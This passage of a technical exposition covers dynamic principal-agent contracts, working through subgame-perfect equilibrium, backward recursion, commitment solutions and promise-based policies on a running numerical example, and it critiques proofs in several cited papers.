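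Limited liability restricts how far this can go. Once d reaches 1, the agent works in s₀ without pay, like someone who takes an unpaid position for the chance of a well-paid one. If d is larger than 1, the principal would like to charge him for the opportunity but cannot, so he keeps the excess. If he prefers s_R, d is negative and she has to pay more than 1. This is also why the price of effort went up in the two-state task.

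All of this depends on the agent earning rent. In Plambeck and Zenios's model the agent earns none, so d would be zero. Wu and colleagues also attribute the agent's interest in future states to the rent he earns because of moral hazard. He may accept a worse deal now to reach a state where he will earn more.

### How the two values add up

As in the one-step problem, payments cancel when the two players' values are added. Wu and colleagues use this to break up the principal's value in any state s:

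V(s) = R(s) − C(s) − U(s)

R(s) is the principal's expected total reward from s onward, before she pays the agent, and C(s) is the agent's expected total effort cost from s onward. Both depend only on the agent's actions. In the running example with effort at both steps, R is 2.8, C is 1.6 and U is 0.2, so the principal's value is R − C − U = 1.

Total expected pay is C + U, the agent's costs plus his rent. For a given plan of action, the principal can therefore gain only by reducing the agent's rent. When she compares plans, she weighs the surplus R − C against the rent. Inducing effort in s₀ as well as in the final states raises the surplus from about 0.76 to 1.2 and the rent from 0.1 to 0.2, so she prefers to induce it. She would reject a plan that raised the surplus but raised the rent by more, even though the two of them together would be better off with it.

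The formula holds only if both players discount future payments at the same rate and agree on the probabilities. Yılmaz and colleagues drop the second condition. Their principal knows the true probabilities of the next state, but the agent may be wrong about them. Her linear program therefore uses the true probabilities in the objective, because they determine what she will pay, and the agent's probabilities in the constraints, because they determine what he will do.

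Suppose, for example, that the agent believes effort in a final state of the running example always produces L, when the true probability is 0.9. A payment of about 0.89 for L is now enough to make him work. This costs the principal 0.8 on average, so she keeps the whole surplus of 0.6. The agent expects to earn 0.09 above his costs but on average only breaks even. The values the two players calculate add up to 0.69, which is more than the actual surplus.

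Yılmaz and colleagues compare shared and differing beliefs in 20 trials on tasks with five states, three actions, three steps, and random rewards and costs. When beliefs differed, the principal promised larger payments on average but paid less, and she was better off than under shared beliefs. The agent overestimated what he would earn. But the principal knew the agent's beliefs exactly in this comparison, and one who had to infer them from his behaviour could not count on the same gain.

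### The jump in the principal's payoff

The one-step example already showed that paying 0.99 for L instead of 1 loses the principal most of her payoff. The same holds in a final state of the full task. As she raises the payment for L there and pays nothing for R, the two payoffs change as follows:

| Payment for L | Agent's action | Principal's payoff | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Idling | 0.156 | 0 |
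| 0.5 | Idling | 0.106 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | Idling | 0.057 | 0.099 |
| 1 | Effort | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1.25 | Effort | 0.275 | 0.325 |

The principal's payoff falls slowly until the payment reaches 1, jumps to 0.5, and then falls faster. The agent's payoff has no jump, because at a payment of 1 he is indifferent between his two actions. The decomposition shows that if the principal pays slightly less than 1, she loses because the surplus shrinks from 0.6 to 0.156, while the agent gains almost nothing.

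The best contract is therefore right at the edge of the jump, which is a problem for any method that improves a contract by small steps in the direction that raises the principal's payoff. Starting from 0.5, such a method would lower the payment to zero, since paying for L is a pure loss to her while the agent idles. Starting from 1.25, it would move down towards 1 and could easily go below it. The linear programs avoid the problem by fixing the action first. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that where the linear programs are impractical, a neural network that Wang and colleagues designed in 2023 to represent functions with jumps could replace them.

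At earlier steps the jump can be larger, because idling also makes a good next state less likely. With the stakes doubled in s_L, lowering the payment in s₀ from 0.9 to 0.89 reduces the principal's total from 1.54 to about 0.62.

The position of the jump also depends on the later contracts and what the agent expects to earn from them. Suppose, in the original example, the principal wrongly believes the agent values s_L above s_R by 0.1. She offers 0.9 in s₀, he idles, and her total falls from 1 to about 0.57. She could make this mistake even if she knew his effort cost and all the probabilities in s₀ exactly.

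### What kind of game this is

The game is general-sum, so the players' payoffs do not add up to a constant, because the surplus depends on the agent's actions. The players move in turn within each step, so neither has to guess what the other is doing at that moment.

The principal can choose from a continuum of contracts, but in each state she needs to consider at most one for each action, the least-payment contract. This leaves her with finitely many options. In s₀ of the running example, she either pays 1 for L and gets effort or pays nothing and gets idling.

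But she cannot draw up the menu for s₀ in advance, because the price of effort there depends on what the agent will earn in s_L and s_R. No contracts follow the final states, so she can work out their menus first.

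## Subgame-perfect equilibrium and how it is computed

If the principal and the agent solve the final states first and then work back to s₀, they arrive at a pair of policies that neither wants to change at any point in the task. Such a pair is a subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), which Ivanov and colleagues use as the solution of their game.

A subgame is the part of a game that remains from some point onward. Here one subgame starts in each state, where the principal is about to make an offer. Another starts after each possible offer, where the agent is about to act. A pair of policies (ρ, π) is an SPE if it meets two conditions:

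- **Agent:** for every state s and every contract b, the action π(s, b) gives him the highest expected total, provided that the principal follows ρ from the next state on.
- **Principal:** for every state s, the contract ρ(s) gives her the highest expected total, provided that the agent follows π.

In the running example's equilibrium, the principal offers 1 for outcome L and nothing for R in every state. The agent works whenever b(L) exceeds b(R) by at least 1, and idles otherwise.

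A textbook subgame can start only where the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. The principal doesn't know the agent's earlier actions, so strictly speaking no subgame starts in s_L or s_R. This doesn't matter here, because an earlier action affects the rest of the game only through its outcome, which the principal has seen.

### Empty threats

Suppose the principal announces at the start that she will pay nothing in s_R. If the agent believes her, s_R is worth nothing to him instead of 0.1, and he will work in s₀ for a payment of 0.9. But if R occurs, paying nothing leaves her with 0.16, while paying 1 for L would leave her with 0.5. An agent who understands this expects to be paid in s_R and ignores the announcement.

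The principal's condition excludes the threat because ρ(s_R) has to be her best contract in s_R, regardless of how it affects the agent in s₀. She would gain from the threat if she could commit to it, but under SPE she cannot.

Empty threats don't help the agent either. He might announce that he will idle unless the principal pays 1.5 for L. If she still offers 1.2 in a final state, he gets 0.28 from working and only 0.12 from idling, so he works.

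The agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing an offer of exactly 1. If he refused it but accepted anything higher, the principal would want to offer as little above 1 as possible. No smallest such amount exists, so she would have no best offer and the game would have no equilibrium. In the final states of this example, he must therefore accept 1 in any equilibrium, so the convention that he breaks ties in her favour is necessary there, as well as simplifying the calculation.

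### Leaders and followers

Control theorists studied the same idea under another name fifty years ago. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move before responding. If the game has many stages and the leader announces all her moves at the start, she will often want to change them later. Simaan and Cruz (1973) made an early contribution to this theory in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, and they also proposed the "feedback Stackelberg" solution, which avoids the problem by construction. *Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) describes this solution as solving a series of one-stage Stackelberg games, starting with the last.

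In Basar, Haurie and Ricci (1985), the follower knows the state, the time and the move the leader has just made, while the leader knows only the state and the time. This information structure fits a principal who offers a contract in each state and an agent who sees the offer before acting, with the contract as the leader's move.

*A Verification Theorem for Stackelberg Stochastic Differential Games in Feedback Information Pattern* (2021) notes that the leader in this solution "merely has a stagewise first-mover advantage". She can count on the follower's response to her current move, but she can't influence him now by promising a move at a later stage. In return, she never has a reason to abandon her plan. *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (2014) calls such solutions strongly time consistent, meaning that the plan is still an equilibrium from any later state, even one the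 players reached by mistake.

Basar and colleagues report that Simaan and Cruz found an example in which the feedback Stackelberg solution does not leave the leader better off. This can happen in a game with several stages because her lead in the later stages changes what the follower expects to earn there, and so how he behaves earlier. In a one-stage game, she can always make the move she would have made without the lead.

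In the running example, the principal benefits greatly from moving first. If the agent had to act without seeing the contract, the principal could not influence his action by paying more, so she would pay nothing and he would idle. She would get about 0.31 over the two steps instead of 1.

Alj, Breton and Haurie (1988), in *Sequential Stackelberg equilibria in two-person games*, included the idea in a general theory of dynamic games. They related a sequential Stackelberg equilibrium to a Nash equilibrium of an extended game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone. For the delegated task, one suitable way to extend the game is to add each pair (s, b) of a state and an offer as a new state. The principal moves in s and the agent in (s, b), so they never move at the same time, and each picks the best available move.

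An earlier version of that work, *Sequential Stackelberg E-Equilibria in Two-Person Games*, uses approximate equilibria, in which a player's payoff may fall short of the best possible by a small amount ε. It then no longer matters that there is no smallest offer above 1, because an offer of 1.001 is good enough. The paper proves that such equilibria exist in a class of sequential games, but it gives an algorithm only for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A principal and an agent both gain from good work, so their problem needs a different method.

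*Stackelberg Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, which deals with continuous time, objects that under this definition the follower's strategy is only locally optimal, and that a leader cannot make him accept a local optimum when he has a better overall strategy. This objection doesn't apply to SPE in a task with finitely many steps, because the agent's condition already requires each action to be his best choice given everything that follows.

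### The backward recursion

Wu and colleagues turn the backward calculation into five lines, which form the first theorem of their paper. Below, the lines use outcomes and a discount factor, as in the model of Ivanov and colleagues. Both players' values are zero once the task is over. The calculation then goes through the states of the last step, the states of the step before it, and so on. For each state s:

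1. Work out what each action a is worth to the agent under a contract b:

   W(s, a; b) = Σₒ P(o | s, a) · b(o) + Q̄(s, a)

2. For each action a, find the least-payment contract that induces it:

   b\*(s, a) = the cheapest non-negative b for which W(s, a; b) ≥ W(s, a′; b) for every other action a′

3. Work out what inducing each action is worth to the principal:

   q(s, a) = expected reward − expected payment under b\*(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)

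4. Choose the action that is worth most to her:

   V(s) = maxₐ q(s, a), reached at the action a\*

5. Record the contract for this state and the agent's value under it:

   ρ(s) = b\*(s, a\*) and U(s) = W(s, a\*; ρ(s))

The first line uses the truncated Q-function Q̄, which contains the agent's effort cost and the values U(s′) already computed for the next step. The second line is a linear program. If it has no solution for some action, the principal drops that action. At least one action always remains, because the action with the highest Q̄ needs no payment. The recursion therefore produces a policy, which proves that an SPE exists.

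Ordinary backward induction passes one number per state back to the previous step, while this recursion passes back two. V(s) measures how much the principal wants the task to reach s. U(s) measures how much the agent wants it to reach s, and therefore how much pay he needs to steer towards it. The U(s) in the fifth line is what the agent earns under the contract that suits the principal best, rather than a goal that either of them chooses.

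For the running example, the recursion solves six linear programs, one for each state and action:

| Line | Quantity | s_L and s_R | s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q̄ for effort | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 1 | Q̄ for idling | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Payment for L that induces effort | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Payment for L that induces idling | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | q for effort | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | q for idling | 0.16 | 0.66 |
| 4 | V, the principal's value | 0.5 | 1 |
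| 5 | U, the agent's value | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The agent will earn 0.1 in the second step whichever state he reaches, so inducing effort costs the same in s₀ as in a final state. The principal keeps 0.5 from the first step and expects 0.5 from the second.

The agent can't gain by changing several actions together, since the incentive constraints already account for such changes. The principal also can't gain by changing several contracts together while the agent's policy stays fixed, because V(s′) is the most she can get from s′ onward.

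The recursion is still in use: Yılmaz and colleagues compute their least-payment contracts in the same way, from the final step to the first.

The recursion finds the SPE, which may not be the principal's best binding plan, although Wu and colleagues call the result her optimal policy. In the fourth line she chooses the contract for s_R by what it earns her from s_R onward, so she passes over any contract that earns her less there, even if it would make the agent cheaper to motivate in s₀.

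### Solving the two problems in turn

Ivanov and colleagues reach the same equilibrium by solving the two players' MDPs in turn. Their procedure, which they call a meta-algorithm, starts from any policy ρ₀ for the principal and repeats two steps:

1. Solve the agent's MDP, with the principal's latest policy held fixed. This gives his best response to every offer in every state.
2. Solve the principal's MDP, with this new agent policy held fixed. This gives her next policy.

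The algorithm is called a meta-algorithm because it doesn't specify how to solve either MDP. Any method will do, including one that learns from experience without being given the transition probabilities.

The empty threat makes a good test. Let the starting policy pay 1 for L in s_L, nothing in s_R and 0.9 for L in s₀. The next table gives a calculation of what happens:

| | Payment for L in s₀ | Payment for L in s_L | Payment for L in s_R | What the principal expects in total | What she gets if the agent knows her new policy |
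|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | – | 1.06 |
| After round 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| After round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 1, the agent responds to the starting policy. He expects no payment in s_R, so he is willing to work in s₀ for 0.9. The principal takes his responses as given. He would work in s_R for 1, which is worth paying once the task is there, so she offers 1 in s_R and keeps the offer of 0.9 in s₀. These offers are inconsistent, because he accepts 0.9 in s₀ only if she pays nothing in s_R.

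In round 2, the agent responds to the new policy. He now expects 0.1 in s_R, so he would idle in s₀ for 0.9 and asks for 1. The principal raises her offer, and the policies have then reached the SPE, so a third round would not change them.

### Why T+1 rounds are enough

Ivanov and colleagues prove that the procedure always reaches an SPE when the task has a last step. They sort the states into layers by time step, numbered from 0 to T. In the running example, layer 0 contains s₀ and layer 1 contains s_L and s_R, so T is 1. They show that each round settles at least one more layer, beginning with the last. A layer is settled when both players' policies are in equilibrium from that layer onward and will not change again.

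No contracts follow the last layer, so the agent's best response there depends only on the offer, his costs and the outcome probabilities, not on the starting policy ρ₀. His responses are therefore correct in round 1, and the principal, who optimises against them, finds the correct contracts in the same round.

Once the later layers are settled, the agent's earnings in them are correct. In a state s in the layer just before them, his response to an offer b depends on b and on those earnings, so it is correct for every possible b. The principal's latest offer in s may still be wrong, but this doesn't matter because the agent responds to whatever offer he sees. She then finds the best contract for s by comparing all possible offers, using the correct responses and future values.

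Neither player's problem in the later layers depends on what happens in earlier ones, so the players get the same answers when they solve those problems again.

There are T+1 layers, so T+1 rounds are enough, but the procedure can finish sooner. In the running example, if ρ₀ pays nothing anywhere, round 1 gives the equilibrium, because the agent has no reason to prefer either final state and asks for 1 in s₀.

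Once a round leaves the principal's policy unchanged, the procedure has finished, so the user does not need to count layers. Each player's policy is then a best response to the other's, which is the definition of an SPE.

The second part of the proof depends on the agent seeing the offer before he acts. Ivanov and colleagues note that the proof uses no other feature specific to contracts, so it covers any game in which one player moves first in each state and the other can respond to every possible move. The first part depends on the task having a last layer. If the task never ends, the procedure has no settled layer to start from and can cycle forever.

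When the model is known, the backward recursion takes less computation because it solves each state once, while the alternating procedure may solve both players' whole problems T+1 times. In a task with 20 steps, that could mean 20 solutions of each MDP. The alternating procedure is useful when nobody can write down the probabilities or sort the states in advance, since a learning program can solve each player's MDP by trial and error. The repeated updates then produce the order of backward induction on their own.

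### When two equilibria pay differently

Ivanov and colleagues also claim in the appendix to their 2024 paper that all SPEs of a finite task give each player the same values. This is usually true, but it fails in a slightly modified version of the running example.

Let outcome L be worth 9/8 to the principal in every state, instead of 14/9. In a final state, she keeps 0.9 · (9/8 − 1) = 0.1125 if she pays for effort, and 0.1 · 9/8 = 0.1125 if she pays nothing. She is indifferent, but the agent is not, since he earns 0.1 in the first case and nothing in the second. She can choose either contract in each of the two final states, which gives four combinations:

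| Payment for L in s_L | Payment for L in s_R | Payment for L needed for effort in s₀ | Principal's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.225 | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.225 | 0 or 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.315 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.225 | 0.09 |

Every row is an SPE because each contract is the best one available in its state. In the first two rows, the principal is indifferent in s₀ as well, so the agent's total depends on what she does there. In the last row, she pays nothing in s₀ and the agent idles.

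The equilibrium in the third row gives the principal 40% more than the other rows. It contains the same threat as before, to pay nothing in s_R, but the threat is now credible because she loses nothing by carrying it out. The agent therefore works in s₀ for 0.9. The convention about the agent's ties can't remove this equilibrium, because the tie is between two of the principal's contracts.

Ivanov and colleagues' argument for unique values contains an error. They suppose that two contracts are equally good for the principal and that the agent prefers one of them. They argue that the principal could then do better by lowering the payments in the contract the agent prefers, so the two contracts could not both have been optimal.

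In s_R, this would mean paying slightly less than 1 for L. But at 0.99 he stops working, and she keeps about 0.01 instead of 0.1125. She can't cut his rent of 0.1 and keep him working, because he would earn the same amount by idling under the same contract. The argument holds if she can see his action and pay for it directly.

Equilibrium values can differ only if the principal is indifferent between inducing two different actions in some state. Several contracts may induce the same action at the lowest cost, but they all have the same expected payment, so each player is equally well off under any of them.

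Such ties are exceptional. If L is worth slightly more than 9/8 in both final states, she pays for effort in both, and if it is worth slightly less, she pays in neither. A near-tie can still matter in practice, as a further calculation shows. Keep the value of L in s₀ at 9/8, and let it differ a little between the final states:

| Value of L in s_L | Value of L in s_R | Where she pays in the second step | Principal's total |
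|---|---|---|---|
| 1.13 | 1.12 | Only in s_L | 0.319 |
| 1.12 | 1.13 | Only in s_R | 0.229 |

The two tasks are almost the same, and each has unique equilibrium values. The principal's total differs by 0.09 between them because their small differences determine which final state the agent prefers to reach. Someone who estimates these values from data could easily rank them in the wrong order and predict the wrong total.

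Exact ties also matter in the T+1 proof, because if the principal switched between equally good contracts from one round to the next, the agent would keep responding to a policy she had just dropped. A fixed tie-breaking rule, such as always choosing the first optimal contract in some list, prevents this. The proof then holds whether or not the equilibrium values are unique.

### Does every round bring the policies closer?

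Ivanov and colleagues also claim that each round of their procedure applies a contraction to the principal's Q-function, measured by the largest difference across all states and contracts. If this were true, two different starting Q-functions would move closer together in every round. They conclude that a user who stops the procedure early still gets policies that have partly converged.

In their proof, they first describe a round as a series of linear operations. They then use the uniqueness of the equilibrium values to argue that the procedure always converges to the same Q-function. Finally, they apply a converse of Banach's theorem to infer a contraction from this convergence to a single point.

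The first step is wrong because the principal's Bellman equation takes a maximum over contracts, which is not a linear operation. The pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a maximum of 1, so if the maximum were linear, their sum (1, 1) would have a maximum of 2, but its maximum is 1. The second step fails in the example where L is worth 9/8.

Even if both steps were sound, the conclusion would not follow for this way of measuring distance. For example, the rule that turns (x, y) into (3y, 0) is linear and takes every starting point to (0, 0) in two applications. But the first application turns (0, 1) into (3, 0), which is three times as far from (0, 0).

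The running example, with L again worth 14/9, shows that the claim itself is false. Two inaccurate Q-functions can agree everywhere except on one contract in s_R, where they differ by 0.001. Both favour paying 1 for L in s_L, but in s_R the first slightly favours paying 1 for L and the second slightly favours paying nothing.

If the procedure continues from the first Q-function, the agent expects to be paid in s_R and will idle in s₀ when offered 0.9. If it continues from the second, he expects nothing in s_R and will work for the same offer. After the next round, the value of that offer is about 0.57 under the first Q-function and 1.09 under the second. The difference between the Q-functions has grown from 0.001 to more than 0.5, whereas a contraction would have reduced it.

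While the agent's policy stays fixed, the principal faces an ordinary MDP, and if γ is below 1, repeatedly applying her Bellman equation brings any two guesses at its solution closer together. The same is true of the agent's problem while the principal's policy stays fixed. This argument does not extend from one round to the next, because a tiny change in the principal's Q-function can change her best contract, and with it the agent's behaviour in earlier states.

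The T+1 result still holds, because its proof settles the layers one by one and uses neither linearity nor a contraction. But this does matter to anyone who stops early. The procedure settles the end of the task first and the start last, so the principal's total from s₀ may be the last value to become reliable. In the run that began with the empty threat, her policy after round 1 was already correct in both final states. If she had stopped there and used that policy with an agent who understood it, she would have received 0.57, less than she gets in equilibrium and less than her starting policy would have earned if she had kept to it.

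## What the principal gains by binding herself in advance

Under SPE the principal cannot use a threat that she would rather not carry out. Suppose instead that she can bind herself by signing a contract for every state before the task starts. The agent reads all the contracts before starting, and nobody can change them later. The principal's best policy under these rules is the commitment solution, or Stackelberg solution.

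In the running example she can sign the threat that SPE ruled out, to pay nothing in s_R. She then needs to offer only 0.9 for L in s₀, and she still pays 1 for L in s_L. Her expected total has three parts:

- from s₀: 0.9 · (14/9 − 0.9) = 0.59
- from s_L, which the task reaches with probability 0.9: 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45
- from s_R, which it reaches with probability 0.1: 0.1 · (0.1 · 14/9) ≈ 0.016

The sum is about 1.056. Ivanov and colleagues report 1.04, against 1 under SPE. They leave out the third part because they value s_R at zero for both players. But an agent who idles in s_R still produces L one time in ten, and the principal then keeps the whole 14/9. With this correction, commitment is slightly more attractive than they claim.

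| | SPE | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for L in s₀ | 1 | 0.9 |
| Payment for L in s_L | 1 | 1 |
| Payment for L in s_R | 1 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 1.2 | 1.156 |
| Agent's rent | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Principal's total | 1 | 1.056 |

The agent loses 0.1 and the principal gains only 0.056. The remaining 0.044 is lost surplus, because the agent does not work in s_R. Effort there would add 0.444 to the surplus, and the task reaches s_R with probability 0.1.

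No other binding policy earns the principal more. To make the agent work in s₀, she has to make his expected payoff after L at least 1 higher than after R. If he idles in s₀, he still gets that difference with probability 0.1, so his rent is at least 0.1. If she also wants effort in s_R, she has to leave him another 0.1 there, which he can collect whatever he did in s₀. If she gives up on effort in s₀, the whole surplus is at most 0.76.

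If L is worth x to the principal in every state, the threat saves her 0.1 in rent but reduces the surplus by 0.1 · 0.8 · (x − 1), so she gains from it only if x is below 2.25. Above that, her best binding policy is the one she would follow under SPE.

### Why both of them would want to change the contract

Suppose the agent works in s₀ but has bad luck, and the task moves to s_R. Replacing the signed contract there with one that pays 1 for L would raise the principal's expected payoff from 0.156 to 0.5 and the agent's from zero to 0.1. The policy gave him enough reason to work, so whenever she carries out the threat, she punishes an agent who did what she wanted.

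If he foresees the change, though, the threat no longer works and he idles in s₀. Offering him a smaller improvement in s_R doesn't help, since any contract that makes him work there leaves him with at least 0.1.

A court does not solve this problem, because courts enforce a contract when one of the parties complains, and in s_R neither would. The principal needs something that stops her from agreeing to a change, such as a program that makes the payments automatically and that neither party can alter. Bollini and colleagues mention blockchain-based contracts as one application of principal-agent models. Concern for her reputation might also stop her. A platform that offers the same terms to thousands of workers has a reason not to change them for one worker, because the others would expect the same.

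Commitment also lets the principal make promises, and a court is enough to enforce them. After L in s₀, the agent's immediate payment and expected rent in s_L must total 1. She can pay him 0.9 immediately and leave him a rent of 0.1 in s_L, or pay nothing immediately and 2 for L in s_L. Both policies bring her 1.056. A principal who is short of cash might prefer the second, but it would fail without a binding contract. Once the task reached s_L, she would offer only 1 for L, and an agent who expected this would not work in s₀ without immediate payment.

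### The case for each solution

The principal can never do worse by being able to commit, because she could always commit to the contracts she would offer in the subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) without commitment. The question is whether a model should assume she can commit.

Ivanov and colleagues choose subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE), the standard solution for games in which players move in sequence. They consider it more realistic because it excludes empty threats. They also object that in some states a committed principal gives up agreements that would benefit both sides, even when the task reached those states by chance alone. SPE is also practical because each player's SPE policy solves an ordinary MDP, so standard learning methods apply. They cite a 2023 result by Gerstgrasser and Parkes that a principal learning a Stackelberg policy has to watch the agent adapt over long episodes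 before she finds out how good her policy is.

Their last argument concerns mistakes. An agent who takes the wrong action by accident may suffer the punishment meant for a shirker. In the running example, a slip in s₀ in fact costs the agent nothing on average, because he is indifferent there under both policies. The principal bears the cost:

| | Agent works in s₀ | Agent idles in s₀ by mistake |
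|---|---|---|
| Principal's total, SPE contracts | 1 | 0.556 |
| Principal's total, commitment contracts | 1.056 | 0.256 |

A slip usually leads to s_R, where the principal has bound herself to an inefficient contract. If the agent slips in s₀ more than about 16% of the time, she earns more from the SPE contracts than from the ones she committed to.

In a one-step problem, the principal can plan for such an agent. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) shows that an efficient method can find the best contract when the agent may take any action nearly as good for him as his best one. The paper contrasts this with work by Gan and colleagues on general leader-follower games, where even approximating the solution to the corresponding problem is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

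Subgame-perfect equilibrium (SPE) seems the better assumption when the two parties can talk again at every step and nothing outside their relationship forces the principal to keep her promises. Commitment fits a principal who publishes her terms once and cannot easily revise them.

### Contracts that depend on the route

In the running example, only outcome L leads to s_L and only R leads to s_R, so setting a contract for each state also sets one for each history. In most tasks, however, several routes can lead to the same state. Remembering which route was taken then lets the principal do more than she could by basing contracts on the current state alone.

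Bollini and colleagues prove this with a small task in which the agent makes two choices. First he can take an action that costs him 1/4 and earns the principal 1, or a free action that earns her nothing. The task then arrives in the same last state either way, where he has three options:

- full effort, which costs 1/2 and always produces a result worth 2 to her
- half effort, which costs 1/8 and produces that result half the time
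- a free action that earns her nothing

To get full effort in the last state, the principal has to pay the agent 3/4 for the good result. This leaves him a rent of 1/4, since he could earn the same from half effort. A memoryless policy, which depends only on the state and the time step, gives him this rent whatever his first action was. She therefore has to pay him a separate 1/4 for the first action, and her total is 2.

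A principal with a memory offers the 3/4 only if the agent took the costly action first, and otherwise pays nothing in the last state. The agent now takes the costly first action without any direct pay, because it leads to a rent of 1/4 that exactly covers its cost. The principal's total rises to 9/4, the entire surplus. Each first action fully determines the next state, so she never has to carry out her threat and loses nothing by making it.

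Being bound and having a memory are separate advantages, as this comparison shows:

| Task | SPE | Best binding policy without memory | Best binding policy with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 1 | 1.056 | 1.056 |
| Running example with s_L and s_R merged | 1 | 1 | 1.056 |
| Bollini and colleagues' task | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |

Zhang and Fang conclude that memoryless policies are "generally suboptimal", though the first row shows an exception.

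### Why the best memoryless policy is hard to find

A principal might still accept a somewhat lower payoff for the simplicity of a memoryless policy, but she may be unable to find the best one. Bollini and colleagues show that, for some fixed fraction δ, it is NP-hard to find a memoryless policy that earns at least 1 − δ of what the best one earns.

The proof turns a known hard problem into a contract problem. The known problem is to find the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network where each point has at most three links. Even approximating the size of this set is NP-hard. The contract problem has one state for each link and one for each point. In a link's state, the agent can move to the state of either end point at a cost of 1/4, or take a free action that leads nowhere useful. Another state sends the task to a randomly chosen point. In each point's state, the agent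 has the same costs of 1/2, 1/8 and zero as in the last state of the previous example.

Suppose the good result is worth 1 to the principal in every point's state. She can pay the agent 3/4 for that result, which induces full effort and leaves each of them 1/4. Or she can pay 1/4, which induces half effort and leaves her 3/8 and him nothing. At a single point considered alone, the lower payment is better for her. But if the point at one end of a link has the higher payment, the agent will bear the cost of moving there without further pay. She therefore wants every link to have the higher payment at one end or the other, with as few higher-paying points as possible, which is the original network problem.

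The difficulty comes from having to offer the same contract to every agent who reaches a given state. If the principal remembers how the agent got there, she can offer a generous contract to one who came along a link and a stingy contract to one who arrived by chance, so she no longer has to weigh one link against another.

Using the history also helps in planning problems with only one decision maker. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies such problems with constraints on parts of a process. A policy that looks only at the current state can earn strictly less than one that uses the history, and the best current-state policy is NP-hard even to approximate. Allowing policies to use the history avoids both the loss and the hardness, as it does in the contract problem.

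### Promises in place of histories

Basing contracts on the history is difficult because there are so many possible histories. A task with 20 steps and two outcomes at each step has more than a million possible sequences of outcomes, too many to write a separate contract for each.

Bollini and colleagues replace the history with a single number, the promised utility ι. This is the total that the principal owes the agent from now on, after his costs, if he follows her recommendations. Given the current state, time step and promise, the policy specifies a contract and a recommended action, possibly chosen by a random draw, and a new promise for each possible next state. They prove that some policy of this form is always as good for the principal as the best policy that uses the full history.

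In the running example with s_L and s_R merged, the first step always leads to the same state, but the principal's promise to the agent depends on whether that step was L or R. After L, she owes him 0.1, so she offers 1 for L. After R, she owes him nothing and offers nothing.

Two conditions make the promises work. In the notation of their model, where pay p(s′) depends on the next state s′, let ι′(s′) be the new promise in s′. The first condition is honesty:

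Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [p(s′) + ι′(s′)] − c(s, a) = ι

His expected pay and future promises, minus his cost, have to add up to what she owes him now. The second is a local incentive constraint for every other action a′:

Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · [p(s′) + ι′(s′)] − c(s, a) ≥ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a′) · [p(s′) + ι′(s′)] − c(s, a′)

This is the constraint from the earlier linear programs, with promises replacing the agent's continuation values. As long as the promises are honest, it rules out longer plans of disobedience in the same way.

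The idea of promises comes from a paper on persuasion by Bernasconi and colleagues, in which a promise is only a minimum. Bollini and colleagues require the exact amount because the principal cannot see the agent's action. A minimum would not work in the running example. If the principal promised the agent at least zero in s_R and then gave him 0.1, she would keep her promise, but he would idle in s₀ when offered 0.9.

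### Filling in the table

The algorithm works backwards, like the recursion for SPE. That recursion stores one value per player for each state. This one stores a whole row for each state, with the most that the principal can earn for every promise she might have to keep:

1. Divide the range of possible promises into a grid with spacing δ.
2. After the last step, give the promise of zero a value of zero, and mark every other promise as impossible.
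3. Go back one step at a time. For each state and each promise on the grid, choose the recommended action, the contract and the next promises that earn her the most, subject to honesty and the local incentive constraints. Look up the value of the next promises in the part of the table that is already complete.
4. At the start, nobody has promised anything yet, so choose the promise with the highest value.

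A final state of the running example gives this row:

| Promise to the agent | Most the principal can earn | How she keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.156 | She pays nothing, and he idles |
| 0.05 | 0.328 | She tosses a coin between the contracts above and below |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | She pays 1 for L, and he works |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | She pays about 1.11 for L, and he works |
| 1 | −0.4 | She pays 2 for L, and he works |

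In s₀, the principal chooses promises for the two final states. Promising the agent 0.01 more in s_R raises his total by 0.01 and, up to a promise of 0.1, lowers hers by about 0.0056. Her best choice is to promise nothing there. The row for s₀ then gives her 1.056 if she owes the agent 0.1, and 1 if she owes him 0.2. The second entry is the SPE outcome, so the table contains both solutions.

The parties would want to renegotiate a final-state promise between 0 and 0.1, because raising it towards 0.1 makes both better off. If they always do so, no promise below 0.1 is believable, and the principal can earn at most 1 in s₀.

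The third step is hard to solve exactly because it multiplies the probability of each recommendation by the payments and requires the next promises to lie on the grid. This makes it a mixed-integer quadratic program, a type of problem with no known fast method in general. Bollini and colleagues first allow the next promises to be any real numbers, which makes the problem equivalent to a linear program, and then round them to the grid. After rounding, each promise can be wrong by up to 2δ. These errors add up over the task, so if it has H steps, the agent may gain up to 4δH² by disobeying.

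A policy is ε-incentive-compatible if the agent can never gain more than ε by disobeying. Setting δ = ε/(4H²) produces such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the task and 1/ε. If the agent obeys it, the principal earns at least as much as under the best fully incentive-compatible policy.

### Repairing an almost incentive-compatible policy

However, the agent has no reason to obey if he gains even a little by disobeying. The contract that pays 0.99 for L in a final state of the running example is ε-incentive-compatible with ε = 0.008, but the principal gets 0.057 instead of the 0.509 she planned for.

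Bollini and colleagues repair the policy by giving him a small share of the principal's reward. Every payment p becomes:

p′ = (1 − √ε) · p + √ε · r

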